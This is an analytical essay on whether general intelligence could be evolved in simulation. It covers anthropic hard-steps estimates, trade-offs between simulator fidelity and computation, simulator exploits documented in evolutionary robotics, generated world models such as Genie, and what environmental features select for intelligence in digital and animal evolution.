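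Hanson estimates that civilisations which expand through space arise about a billion light years apart. A cube of that size contains around 10^20 planets, so Erdil took the chance of success on any one planet in ten billion years to be 10^-20. Raising the chance to roughly even odds means extending the time by a factor f such that

f^n = 10^20, so f = 10^(20/n)

With ten hard steps, f is 100; with two it is 10^10, and with one it is 10^20. Erdil took ten as Hanson's best guess. Ahuja and Schmidt report a best guess of about six, with a plausible range of 3 to 12, and summarise the correction as up to six orders of magnitude. The formula gives about 10^3.3 for six steps and about 10^6.7 for three, which is slightly above their stated maximum.

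The correction is smaller than the number of planets because one long run is more useful than many short ones. A search that has completed four hard steps can keep working on the fifth, whereas evolution on a new planet has to start over. But a longer run multiplies T in the formula for computation, which increases the computation for both the brains and the environment. It also worsens the running-time problem, because the extra events have to happen in order.

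The estimate of computation may not need correcting for luck. In Hanson's model, the hard steps on a planet where intelligence evolves should be spread fairly evenly over its history, with gaps about as long as the time left before the planet becomes uninhabitable. Earth probably has hundreds of millions of years left, so the change from apes to humans, which took only a few million, was too quick to be a hard step. If what matters for general intelligence evolved in that period, as Erdil thinks it may have, luck adds nothing to the computation needed to repeat it. A search that starts with working neurons also skips any hard steps that came before them, such as the origin of life.

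All of this depends on Hanson's model, particularly the estimated distance between civilisations. Erdil remained unsure whether the argument succeeds, and noted that in an infinite universe there is no obvious limit to how lucky the Earth could have been.

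## When more realism helps and when it wastes computation

A programmer with a fixed amount of computation can use it to simulate a more detailed world or more lives in a cruder one. The two sides disagree about which is better because they expect different benefits from the detail. Roboticists who develop robot controllers in simulation have faced the same choice since the 1990s, and some have measured the results.

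### Progress per unit of computation

Suppose a search has a budget of B operations, each trial takes c operations, and each generation has M trials. The search can then run B/(c × M) generations, so halving c doubles the number of generations.

What each generation achieves depends on how well the simulator ranks the candidates. Animal breeders have a similar problem when they select on one trait to improve another, such as choosing cows by their first month's milk to raise the yield for the whole year. They predict the result with a version of the breeder's equation. In its simplest form it is

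progress per generation = i × r × σ

Here σ is the spread (standard deviation) of true fitness in the population, and true fitness is performance at whatever the programmer really wants. The correlation between simulated and true fitness is r, which is 1 if the simulator ranks candidates perfectly and 0 if its scores are no better than random. The selection intensity, i, is how many standard deviations above average the chosen parents score in the simulator. Breeding from the top fifth gives an i of about 1.4. If r is 0.5, those parents' true fitness averages only 0.7 standard deviations above the mean, because the rest of their high score came from the simulator's errors. The formula assumes that offspring inherit all of their parents' advantage and that mutation replaces the variation that selection uses up.

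Compare a detailed simulator with a crude one that needs a hundredth of the computation, given a budget of a million units and generations of 100 candidates:

| | Detailed simulator | Crude simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per trial | 100 | 1 |
| Generations | 100 | 10,000 |
| Correlation with true fitness | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Progress per generation, in units of σ | 1.26 | 0.84 |
| Total progress | 126 | 8,400 |

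The crude simulator makes about 67 times as much progress, and would still make more with any correlation above 0.009. The true advantage would be smaller, because no real search would keep improving at a constant rate for 10,000 generations, but the crude simulator could lose much of its lead to diminishing returns and still make more progress.

The crude simulator can lose its advantage if running the creatures' brains takes much more computation than running the world. Suppose the brain adds 1,000 units to every trial. A trial then takes 1,100 units in the detailed simulator and 1,001 in the crude one. The detailed simulator makes one and a half times as much progress per generation for 10 per cent more computation, or about 37 per cent more progress per unit of computation. With these correlations, it is better whenever the brain takes more than 197 units per trial. Crude worlds therefore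 have their greatest advantage early in a search, when brains are small. By the time brains are human-sized, using a graphics card to simulate each creature's world adds so little to the total computation that even a slight improvement in r would justify it.

The benefit of extra trials also depends on whether the search can use them to run more generations. If the number of generations is fixed, perhaps because the creatures need a long childhood, the crude simulator can only test more candidates in each one. The best of 100 candidates scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. If only the best candidate breeds, the population would advance 2.26 units per generation with the detailed simulator and 2.31 with the crude one, so a hundred times as many trials would barely make up for the lower correlation.

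### How candidates exploit a simulator's errors

The calculation also assumes that r stays the same throughout the search, but r depends on the population as well as the simulator. At first, most differences between candidates may affect simulated and true fitness in much the same way. But if a mutation then gives one candidate a high score by exploiting a simulator error, and its descendants take over, the scores no longer predict true fitness well.

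If this happened to the crude simulator after 100 generations and r fell to zero, its progress would stop at 84 units, compared with 126 for the detailed one, and the remaining 9,900 generations would add nothing. If exploiting the error made candidates worse at the real task, r would be negative. At −0.1, the search would lose 0.14 units per generation and undo all its progress in another 600 generations. The crude simulator would match the detailed one if its correlation held for 150 generations, only 1.5 per cent of its run, but there is no guarantee that it would hold that long.

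*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such failures. Several come from the computer scientist Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved creatures made of jointed blocks in a simulated physical world. His simulator calculated movement in small steps, using a simple method that was accurate for ordinary motion but accumulated errors when things moved quickly. Some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, and the resulting errors gave them extra energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Other creatures evolved to knock the corners of two body parts together, which triggered a bug in the collision code and threw them into the air.

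Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with a measure meant to save computation. Their simulator of soft-bodied robots used longer time steps for creatures made of fewer cells, because it estimated that small bodies would be more stable. Evolution reduced the creatures to a few cells, in effect selecting for bodies that made the simulation less accurate. With the longer steps, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision, and the force it then applied to push them out made the creatures vibrate and drift rapidly across the floor.

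Robert Feldt's attempt to evolve a braking system for aircraft landing on a carrier shows how r can become negative. Some controllers applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot and gave a perfect score to what would have been a catastrophic landing.

More accurate physics would have prevented these failures, but not all the failures in the collection. When Sims first rewarded creatures for their average speed over ten simulated seconds, they evolved into tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over. Perfectly realistic physics would have produced the same result, because real towers fall over too. The fault was in the fitness function, and Sims fixed it by letting the creatures settle before he measured their speed.

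The collection can't show how common such exploits are, because its editors chose 32 stories out of 90 submissions for being surprising. It does show that researchers can often fix the flaws that allow them. After Sims corrected his simulator, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Cheney's team increased the damping at the ground, set a minimum body size and changed how the program chose its time steps. William Punch and his physicist collaborators were less successful in their search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists corrected their model, the search found a result that broke a different physical law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

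### Simulating only what a task needs

In the mid-1990s some roboticists feared that, as robots became more complicated, accurate simulators would need so much computation that they would run no faster than the real world. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, proposed using a simpler simulator to close the reality gap, the loss of performance when a controller that evolved in simulation runs on a real robot. He argued that a simulator needs to represent only the few interactions on which the desired behaviour depends, which he called the base set. Everything else in the simulation should vary at random from one trial to the next. A controller that relies on an invented detail will then succeed in some trials and fail in others, so selection will favour controllers that ignore it. The base set should vary slightly too, so that controllers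 can cope with its inaccuracies.

The variation has to be between trials. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and his colleagues had added extra noise throughout every trial, and the controllers evolved to use the noise. They scored well in simulation but failed on the robot.

Jakobi tested his method with the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. The robot had to drive down a corridor, pass a lamp on one side and, at a T-junction, turn towards the side where the lamp had been, which requires a simple kind of memory. His simulator replaced the T-junction with two straight corridors. The virtual robot drove down the first, and the program then turned it ninety degrees and put it in the middle of the second. This left a wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening, so the program made the sensor readings from that area sometimes high, sometimes low and sometimes random. It also varied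 the corridor's width and length, the robot's starting angle and the size of the lit area between trials.

The simulator consisted of about 300 lines of code and two tables containing 152 numbers in total. A good controller typically evolved in around 1,000 generations, equivalent to more than seventeen months of real driving. The run took about four hours on a 1990s workstation, some 3,000 times faster than real time. Jakobi then put one of the evolved controllers on a real Khepera robot and ran it sixty times in corridors of three widths. It turned the right way every time, even in an 11-centimetre corridor, narrower than any in the simulation.

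In a second experiment, a robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square. Other researchers at Sussex University had evolved controllers for this task on the physical robot in about 36 hours, but these were only about 80 per cent reliable and failed when the lighting changed. Jakobi's simulator did little more than make pixels on the shapes brighter than pixels on the walls. It gave random values to pixels showing the floor or ceiling. The controllers evolved in it worked on the real robot under lamps flashing at different rates, where the earlier ones had failed completely.

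These results are strong evidence that evolved behaviour can work in the real world without a realistic simulator. Thompson's evolved circuit raised the worry that designers cannot foresee every physical effect a search will use. The results partly answer it, because randomising an effect makes it useless to the search. But the designer still has to choose a base set that is sufficient for the task. Jakobi warned that someone too keen to save computation could leave out so much that success became impossible, and that too much random variation could prevent good controllers from evolving. He could choose a base set for a T-maze because he knew how a robot might solve one, but nobody has a comparable list for general intelligence.

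### Checking a few candidates more carefully

A programmer can also combine crude and accurate tests. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, describe a method that evaluates most candidates in simulation but tries a few on the real robot. From the differences, the program learns to predict how well the simulator will match reality for candidates that have never run on the robot. The search then looks for candidates that score well in simulation and for which the simulator is likely to be right. A twitching swimmer would get a high simulated score, but after a few real tests the program would predict that similar candidates will fail on the robot.

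Occasional checks add little computation. In the earlier example, giving one candidate in 1,000 an accurate test that takes 100 units would raise the average computation per trial from 1 unit to 1.1. The search could still run about 9,100 generations, with one check every ten generations. If these checks kept r at 0.6, the search would make about 60 times as much progress as one that used only the detailed simulator. Whether they would be enough depends on how quickly exploits spread and how easily the program can detect them.

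In *Physical Scaffolding Accelerates the Evolution of Robot Behavior*, Buckingham and Bongard (2017) propose a series of increasingly realistic simulators that ends with physical reality. Successful robots move up the series, and data from each level helps correct the transfer from the level below. For evolving intelligence, such a series would suit the earlier idea of adding detail to the world as the creatures' brains grow.

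### A comparison of two levels of physics

*Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct test of whether extra detail is worth the computation. The team trained four-legged robots to navigate to a given point in an unfamiliar building, using a depth camera and no map. Their method was reinforcement learning, which improves a single neural network by trial and error instead of breeding from a population, but it involves the same choice between a more detailed simulation and more experience in a simpler one.

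Truong and colleagues trained networks to control three robots in two simulation programs, comparing detailed and crude versions of the simulation with the same hardware and three days of training for each. The detailed version calculated the forces on the robot's joints and its contacts with the ground 240 times a second. The crude version skipped this physics. Once a second, the network chose a speed and direction, and the program moved the robot straight to the resulting position, or left it where it was if something was in the way. The networks trained without physics did better overall, and often even when tested in a simulator with physics. For one robot, 62 per cent of attempts succeeded after crude training, compared with 24 per cent after detailed training.

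The researchers then tested networks on a real Spot robot in the lobby of an office building, with fifteen runs for each type of training. The networks trained without physics reached the goal every time. Those trained with physics reached it in 40 per cent of runs when trained in one simulation program and 67 per cent when trained in the other, and they had many more near-collisions.

Speed explains part of the difference. In a separate comparison, the crude simulator was about 23 times faster, providing 500 million steps of experience in three days, while the detailed one provided 50 million in seven. Truong and colleagues also found that the networks trained with physics had adapted to the peculiarities of their own simulator. One succeeded in about 50 per cent of attempts there but only 22 per cent in the other program, although both programs used the same physics engine.

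Accuracy can still help. A few measurements from the real Spot were useful, even though a full simulation of its legs was not. Spot's manufacturer does not publish the software that moves its legs, so the detailed simulator had to use a different walking controller, and some of its added detail was wrong. The team measured how far the real Spot's speed differed from the speed it was told to use, and added random errors of that size to the crude simulator. The robot then took more direct routes, and its score for path efficiency rose from about 83 per cent to 88 or 89.

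The experiment also depended on a robot that could already walk. Truong and colleagues say that accurate physics remains essential for learning to walk or to handle objects with dexterity. A programmer evolving intelligence could also give creatures a ready-made ability to move and use the search to evolve how they decide where to go. Brooks would object that learning to move is the hard part. The experiment can't settle that, because its navigation network was given a walking controller and didn't have to learn to walk.

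### Fidelity when nothing has to leave the simulation

In all these experiments, true fitness means success on a physical robot. Anyone can measure it by running the controller on the robot, and fitness in a perfect simulator would, by definition, have a correlation of 1 with it. Creatures evolved for general intelligence, however, could spend their whole lives in the simulation, and the programmer wants them to reason and learn, not to operate a particular body.

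Survival in a perfect copy of the Earth would have a correlation of 1 with survival on Earth, but its correlation with intelligence could be very low, since beetles survive so well without reasoning. If that correlation were 0.1, selecting for scores on puzzles with a correlation of 0.3 would produce three times as much progress in intelligence per generation, other things being equal, even if the copy of the Earth took no computation to run. A sceptic can still argue from precedent that the Earth did produce people, but the robot experiments don't strengthen that argument.

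Some simulator errors also stop mattering if the creatures never have to leave the simulation. Twitching might propel a swimmer in a way that real physics wouldn't allow, but finding food could still require a good memory and a plan. The errors that still matter are those that remove the need for intelligence. Lehman and colleagues describe one in *NERO*, a video game in which players train evolving robots and can put up walls to teach them to go around obstacles. A bug in the game engine let the robots evolve a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls, so they no longer had to find a way around. The developers had to fix the bug to make the walls useful, but they didn't have to make the walls more realistic in any other way.

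A programmer could watch for such shortcuts by adapting Mouret, Koos and Doncieux's method. The program would occasionally give a few creatures a broad examination on problems unlike any in their world, which would replace the trial on a real robot as the accurate test. If their scores in the simulation kept rising while their examination results did not, r would have fallen.

The formula also contains σ, but the robot experiments provide very little evidence about it. If no creature in a population reasons better than the others, σ is zero and selection cannot improve reasoning, however accurate the simulator is. Jakobi's controllers had about ten neurons, and he had good reason to think a network that small could solve his maze. The experiments therefore show how to select for a behaviour that evolution can already produce, but not which worlds would allow it to produce general intelligence,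 which is the question in dispute.

### Worlds generated by neural networks

Since 2025, programmers have also been able to get a detailed world from a world model, a neural network that learns from data how scenes change and how actions affect them, and generates the scene as someone moves through it. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) introduced a Google DeepMind model that turns a written description into a world that a user can explore at 24 frames per second. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds*, the model generates each frame from up to a minute of what came before. Its successor, Genie 4, appeared in October 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* reports that it has better physics, sound and characters that can hold conversations, and that users can add people or change the weather while the world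 is running.

These models greatly reduce the work of designing a world, but not necessarily the computation needed to run it. Suppose one chip performing 10^15 FLOP/s can generate one world in real time. That is 2,000 times Sempere's figure for Minecraft and about as much as Cotra allows for a human brain. If each creature had its own world, this would double the computation for a human-sized brain but multiply it about ten million times for a fly-sized one. Putting many creatures in one world would help, but PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025) lists interactions between several agents and the small range of available actions among Genie 3's weaknesses. A world that runs in real time is also as slow as physical robots, while Jakobi's few hundred lines of code ran thousands of times faster.

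One computational advantage of a generated world is that the network that generates it typically performs about the same number of operations for each frame, whatever the frame shows. A crowded market therefore takes about as much computation as an empty room, whereas in an ordinary physics engine, each additional object that can collide with others adds computation. Generated worlds may therefore suit creatures with large brains that need very varied surroundings.

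The main weakness of world models such as Genie 4 is memory. The Indian Express reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. Parker-Holder and Fruchter had already claimed "a few minutes" for Genie 3, so the doubling may refer to the one minute of earlier frames that Genie 3 takes into account. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* reports that details drift and objects suddenly change or disappear. A thirty-day life contains 21,600 two-minute periods. A jay that hid acorns in such a world could not count on finding them later the same day, let alone in winter, so selection would not favour hiding them. In a grid world, the program can store an acorn's position as two numbers for as long as the simulation runs. The grid world is therefore more faithful for selecting creatures that plan ahead, even though it looks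 less realistic.

Errors in a generated world are also harder to correct. Sims could find the faulty collision code and rewrite it, but a world model's physics is spread across the numbers in a large network, so there is no single line to change. Generating thousands of different worlds would not solve the problem either. Jakobi's method works only if an unrealistic feature varies so much that its instances have nothing in common, and a mistake the network has learned may appear in every world it generates. TechRadar notes that an AI trained in such worlds could become very good at solving problems that exist only there.

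Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* says the system uses Gemini models, the company's general-purpose AI models, to help keep its simulations coherent. The first creature to speak would need a listener, and such a model could act as one. But the model would have learned from human language and would already reason far better than the creatures, so the programmer would be supplying even more of the intelligence than with a graded series of tests.

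## Which features of an environment select for intelligence

Intelligence can evolve in a simulated world that lacks most physical detail only if selection for it depends mainly on other features. The most likely are clutter, variety, other creatures, delayed consequences, and problems that get harder in small steps. A programmer can put all of these into a world that takes little computation to run. A sceptic can reply that they produce intelligence only when real physics connects them. Several experiments have changed one of these features and measured the effect, and biologists have compared the conditions in which clever animals evolved.

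### Problems that get harder in small steps

The clearest evidence about graded difficulty comes from Avida, a digital world whose creatures, like Tierra's, are programs that copy themselves. Avida has no bodies or physics, but it can give extra processor time to a program that correctly performs a logical operation on 32-bit strings, which lets the program copy itself faster. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used these rewards to study how a complicated ability evolves.

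The hardest operation they rewarded was EQU ("equals"), which compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The programs had only one logical instruction, nand, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five nands, coordinated with instructions that move the data around. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. They also rewarded eight simpler operations. The reward doubled with each extra nand an operation needed, from a factor of 2 for the easiest to 32 for EQU.

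Each run began with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that was 50 instructions long and could copy itself but could not perform logic operations. Each run lasted about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations.

| Operations rewarded | Runs | Runs in which EQU evolved |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The difference between 46 and 34 per cent could be due to chance. EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two simpler operations went unrewarded, so none of them was essential. But it never evolved in the 50 runs that rewarded none of the simpler operations. The populations in those runs tried more genomes, 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million, because selection favoured short programs that reproduced quickly. The 50 failures make a success rate above about 6 per cent unlikely, though they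 don't prove that EQU could never evolve without the simpler rewards.

The mutation rate helps explain the result. At each birth, the chance that a copying error would change one particular instruction into another was about 1 in 10,000. A run contained roughly 57 million births, so a specific change occurred thousands of times. A specific pair of changes occurred in the same birth about once every two runs, and a specific set of three about once in 17,500 runs. By the researchers' count, the ancestor needed at least 16 changes to perform EQU. EQU is more likely to evolve than these figures suggest, because many different programs perform it and harmless changes can build up over generations. Still, rewards for simpler operations let selection preserve a few useful changes at a time.

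The path to EQU could include harmful mutations. In one run, the mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed the program's ability to perform a simpler operation and more than halved its fitness. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared.

The researchers chose simpler operations that could serve as building blocks for EQU. In the first program to perform EQU in that run, 22 of the 35 instructions it needed for EQU also served simpler operations. But EQU is a logical operation on two inputs, which is much simpler than reasoning, and nobody knows which simpler abilities, if any, could serve as building blocks for general reasoning. Still, the experiment shows that small steps can determine whether evolution succeeds in a world with no physics.

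### Rougher ground with the same physics

In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) evolved bodies with up to ten limbs in a rigid-body physics simulator and varied the difficulty of the environment. Some populations had to cross flat ground. Others had to cross hills, steps and rubble, which the program rearranged for every attempt. A third set had to push a box to a target over similar ground.

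The program repeatedly picked four bodies at random, copied the best of them with a mutation and deleted the oldest body in the population. Each new body got an untrained neural network, which had 5 million steps of experience to learn to control it. Offspring inherited their parent's body shape but nothing its network had learned. A run tested about 4,000 bodies over some ten generations and took less than sixteen hours on 1,152 processors.

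Gupta and colleagues then tested ten of the best bodies from each environment on eight new tasks, such as climbing a slope and manoeuvring a ball, using new networks trained from scratch. The bodies from the box-pushing world did better than those from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. Bodies from rough ground without a box did better than the flat-ground bodies on five of the six tasks that didn't involve moving objects, but about the same on the two that did involve moving objects. The bodies from the harder environments had a larger advantage when the networks had only a fifth as much time to learn.

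All three environments used the same physics, so the differences must have come from what the bodies had to do. But because the experiment did not vary the accuracy of the physics, it doesn't show how much accuracy the search needed. A moderate sceptic could even count it as support for their view, because the bodies from harder environments were more stable and used less energy, and stability is an advantage only where things can fall over. Each environment also had only three evolutionary runs, which is few for judging how much the results depend on chance.

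A more serious limitation is that the experiment evolved bodies, not brains. Gupta and colleagues call a body intelligent if a network can quickly learn to use it for new tasks, which is reasonable to measure but isn't general intelligence.

In Grimmer's example of young birds, a final exam could not distinguish fast learners from slow ones. Gupta and colleagues scored bodies only on performance at the end of learning, yet the time needed to reach a fixed standard halved within ten generations. This seems to have happened because stable, efficient bodies both learned sooner and finished with better scores. A designer may therefore get some selection for fast learning without rewarding it directly, if the features that speed up learning also improve final performance.

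### Clutter and the value of planning

Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, measured when thinking ahead helps an animal. Their world is a 15-by-15 grid on which a prey animal has to reach a refuge at least fourteen moves away. A predator that moves one and a half times as fast, on average, chases the prey most of the time and moves randomly the rest of the time. Obstacles on some squares block both movement and sight.

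One kind of prey plans by imagining up to 5,000 possible future states before each move, enough to look about six moves ahead. The other relies on habit. It chooses a route that has worked before, favouring the more successful ones, and follows it to the end.

Across 200 layouts with ten levels of clutter, planning significantly improved the prey's survival only when the clutter was moderate. When obstacles were sparse, the prey had little to hide behind, and the best routes followed the edges of the board. Dense obstacles left it few routes to choose from. At moderate levels, it could slip behind an obstacle, see which way the predator went and choose its next move accordingly.

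Mugan and MacIver measured clutter by its entropy, which depends on the proportion of squares that contain obstacles. If their figures are in bits, planning helped when roughly 18 to 33 of the 225 squares were blocked, but made no significant difference with 12 or fewer, or with 43 or more. The obstacles were plain black squares. Simulating each one as a tree with thousands of moving leaves would have added computation without making planning more useful, unless the leaves changed what the animals could see or where they could go.

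This result also qualifies the environmental complexity thesis, that the function of cognition is to deal with a varied environment. Adding obstacles made planning more useful only up to a point. Its usefulness depended on how many worthwhile choices the prey had and whether it could see enough to choose between them. In layouts with the greatest variety of routes, planners that could see at most five squares ahead did no better than habitual prey with unrestricted vision.

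The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of planning. Habitual prey ignored the predator once they had chosen a route, so part of the planners' advantage may have come from reacting to it. A fairer test would have compared the planners with prey that had no foresight but stepped behind the nearest obstacle whenever they saw the predator. The planners also had a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator behaved, and there was no penalty for the extra thinking. The researchers wrote both strategies, so nothing evolved in the experiment. It shows where selection might favour planning, but it doesn't show that an evolutionary search would find it.

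Planning may be less demanding than it looks, however. Mugan and MacIver also tested prey that planned only when entering or crossing well-connected areas and otherwise followed habits. These prey survived about as often as those that planned all the time. A creature might therefore benefit from planning long before it could plan every move, which would add another small step by which planning could evolve.

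### Rivals and generated tasks

Opponents can make a world harder without the programmer adding anything to it, as in AlphaGo's games against itself. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, the physics and rules stayed the same while the players' strategies changed. Hiders learned to barricade themselves with boxes, seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the barricades, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps away first.

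At about the same time, researchers began building programs that generate tasks, as Clune later proposed on a larger scale. POET (2019) evolved obstacle courses together with the two-legged walkers that had to cross them. DeepMind's XLand (2021) generated 3D games for a population of learners, and Kinetix (2024) generated 2D puzzles made of jointed shapes. Agents trained in XLand and Kinetix could do some new tasks. But the designers decided what kind of task each program could generate, so a walker in POET could become very good at crossing rough ground but at nothing else. Most of these projects also relied on reinforcement learning or similar training rather than on natural selection among creatures that live and die.

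In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) evolved populations of more than 60,000 creatures on grids of up to a million squares, without tasks or scores. The physics includes little more than water that flows downhill. A creature needs water and energy to live, and it can reproduce once it has gathered enough of both and enough "biomass", the material from which the program makes its offspring. Each creature has a small neural network, and its offspring inherit a slightly mutated copy.

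One of the simulated worlds is a beach. Creatures that wander inland tend to die of thirst and leave their biomass behind, so material that the population needs gradually moves out of the sea. In one run the creatures had no sense of direction, and the population died out after about 185,000 steps. In another run they had a simple compass, and after 150,000 steps some of them had evolved to walk inland, feed on the remains and return to the water. By 200,000 steps they had cleared the beach of remains.

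This behaviour evolved in every run on grids of 256 by 256 squares or larger when the creatures had a compass. It evolved less reliably on smaller grids, where populations were also more likely to die out. A bigger world with more creatures therefore helped, even though its physics was no more detailed. Bejjani and colleagues similarly found that creatures that could see a patch of 7 by 7 squares moved less, ate more and killed with about three-quarters of their attacks, and that these benefits were more consistent in large worlds.

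These skills are useful, but simple rules are enough to produce them. On an island, a creature that keeps walking east or west always gets back to the water, and the feeding trips evolved in all four runs. No such rule works around a lake, where the trips evolved in two of four runs. The networks have no memory, so creatures could not learn during their lives or remember where they had found food. The programmers also supplied the compass and the eyes, so the creatures did not have to evolve new senses, the problem that worried Bird and Layzell.

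None of these experiments provides much evidence about consequences that take a long time to arrive. Mugan and MacIver's chases lasted about nineteen steps in the open, and creatures without memory can't use earlier experience. Late consequences plausibly select for foresight, but so far the support for this idea comes from general reasoning and animal behavior rather than simulations.

### Why some animals evolved large brains

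Biologists have proposed both ecological and social explanations for large brains. On the ecological view, large brains help animals avoid predators or find food that is scattered, hidden or seasonal. On the social view, they help animals keep track of allies and rivals. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar gave the social view much of its influence in the 1990s by showing that primates that live in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain.

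Later studies have given less support to the social brain hypothesis. In 2017, DeCasien, Williams and Higham compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. In 2018, González-Forero and Gardner modelled how human ancestors might have divided their energy between brain, body and reproduction. The model produced brains and bodies of human size when about 60 per cent of the challenges were ecological, 30 per cent involved cooperation and 10 per cent involved competition between groups.

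A correlation with fruit has two possible explanations. Ripe fruit is hard to find, so a better memory may bring in more of it. Fruit is also rich in energy, so it may help to feed a brain that would have been useful anyway. In the earlier example of wet and dry seasons, the first effect raises the clever creature's chance of success, and the second reduces the burden of feeding its brain. Griesser and colleagues' 2023 comparison of 1,176 bird species suggests that this burden matters a great deal. The amount that parents provide for their young strongly predicted brain size, and adding the adults' ecological and social conditions improved the prediction only slightly.

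What a simulated environment needs depends on which explanation is right. If energy was the main obstacle to larger brains, the programmer can give every creature enough of it and needn't simulate fruit. If larger brains mainly helped animals find food, the world needs food worth remembering, which a grid can provide. If they mainly helped animals deal with one another, the world needs many creatures that can recognise each other. None of these explanations seems to require simulating atoms. But brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence, since crows match apes on some tests with far smaller brains, and it is hard to separate causes from effects by comparing living species.

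Mugan and MacIver offer a more specific ecological explanation. When vertebrates began to move onto land about 380 million years ago, they could see roughly a hundred times as far as in water. According to *A short natural history of mental time travels*, most of what a fish can see is within striking range, so fast reflexes are more useful to it than deliberation. An animal on land may see a predator early enough to consider what to do.

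On this account, a physical fact about light and water had a large effect on the evolution of planning. A programmer can reproduce that effect without realistic physics by changing one number, the distance a creature can see. This is a good example of functional fidelity, although one who had never thought about vision in water might have set the number wrongly.

### Clever animals in very different habitats

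The move to land can't be the whole explanation, because octopuses live in the sea and are clever too. Their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom note that octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and that they have good memories and use tools. Crows and elephants are more closely related to humans, with ancestors that separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, respectively. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows also deceive one another to protect their food stores.

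Octopuses, crows and apes live in very different ways. Most octopuses live alone on the seabed and die within a few years. Crows fly, live much longer and spend a lot of time with other crows. Apes climb trees and raise their young for years. The kind of intelligence these animals share therefore doesn't seem to depend on air, trees, company or a long life. Octopuses became clever in a different environment from the one in which our own ancestors evolved, which is strong evidence that a simulated world doesn't have to closely resemble our ancestors' environment.

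Comparing these animals provides much weaker evidence against a sceptic who says that intelligence can evolve only in a world with realistic physics. The animals all evolved on the same planet under the same laws of physics, so comparing them can't show what would have happened without real physics. Physics does vary between digital worlds, but nothing in them has become as clever as a crow, so they don't directly test whether intelligence could evolve without realistic physics either.

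The animals also share a starting point. Shulman and Bostrom point out that neurons evolved only once, and that the common ancestor may have had some less obvious feature that later made intelligence possible. Eyes depend on this kind of shared inheritance. Octopuses, flies and people have very different eyes, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which their common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom think it unlikely that the Earth's geology poses a serious hidden problem for AI designers, but less implausible that early neurons do. If they do, designers would again need a better model neuron.

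The comparison also doesn't extend to human intelligence, which evolved only once. Octopus brains may work in a way that can't support much greater intelligence. On the other hand, the first species with advanced technology may prevent a second from evolving. Humans may have done this by becoming the dominant tool-users and contributing to the extinction of their closest relatives. The fact that no second species reached human-level intelligence is therefore only weak evidence that the last step to it was hard.

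### Why digital evolution stalls

A sceptic can point out that, after more than thirty years of experiments, no population evolved in a computer has come close to the general competence of a rat or a crow. These animals can find food, recognise individuals, remember places and solve unfamiliar problems. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) says that most artificial systems fall short of the unlimited innovation seen in biology.

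Researchers aim for open-ended evolution, but *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that they don't agree on how to define it. Some require only that new behaviours keep appearing. Others also require that complexity be able to grow without limit, so they need a way to measure it. Neither definition requires intelligence, and a world could produce new kinds of parasite for ever without producing anything that reasons.

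The simplest explanation for the lack of clever digital creatures is that the experiments were too small. Bejjani and colleagues' largest runs took about ten hours on one H100 chip, which could perform at most 3.6 × 10^19 operations in that time. Cotra estimates that the brains of all the animals alive at one time perform that many in about four microseconds. The creatures' own networks used far fewer operations, about 6 × 10^15 even if 60,000 creatures were alive for all 2 million steps and each decision took 50,000 operations. By Cotra's estimate, one human brain performs that many in about six seconds.

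Creatures that learn during their lives need more computation still. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) describes a search in which each of 150 creatures learns for 100,000 steps before the program scores it. The first generation therefore takes 15 million steps of learning, for networks that start with a single hidden neuron. Experiments on this scale were very unlikely to evolve the intelligence of a crow, so their failure to do so is almost no evidence about whether their worlds were realistic enough.

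However, a shortage of computation explains slow progress better than it explains why progress stops. In Bejjani and colleagues' run with a compass, the creatures had cleared the beach after a tenth of the run and changed only slightly after that. Such a plateau could still be a long wait for the next improvement. If an improvement in Avida had required three specific changes in a single birth, none useful alone, the population would almost certainly have looked permanently stuck. But a population can also plateau because its world rewards no further improvements.

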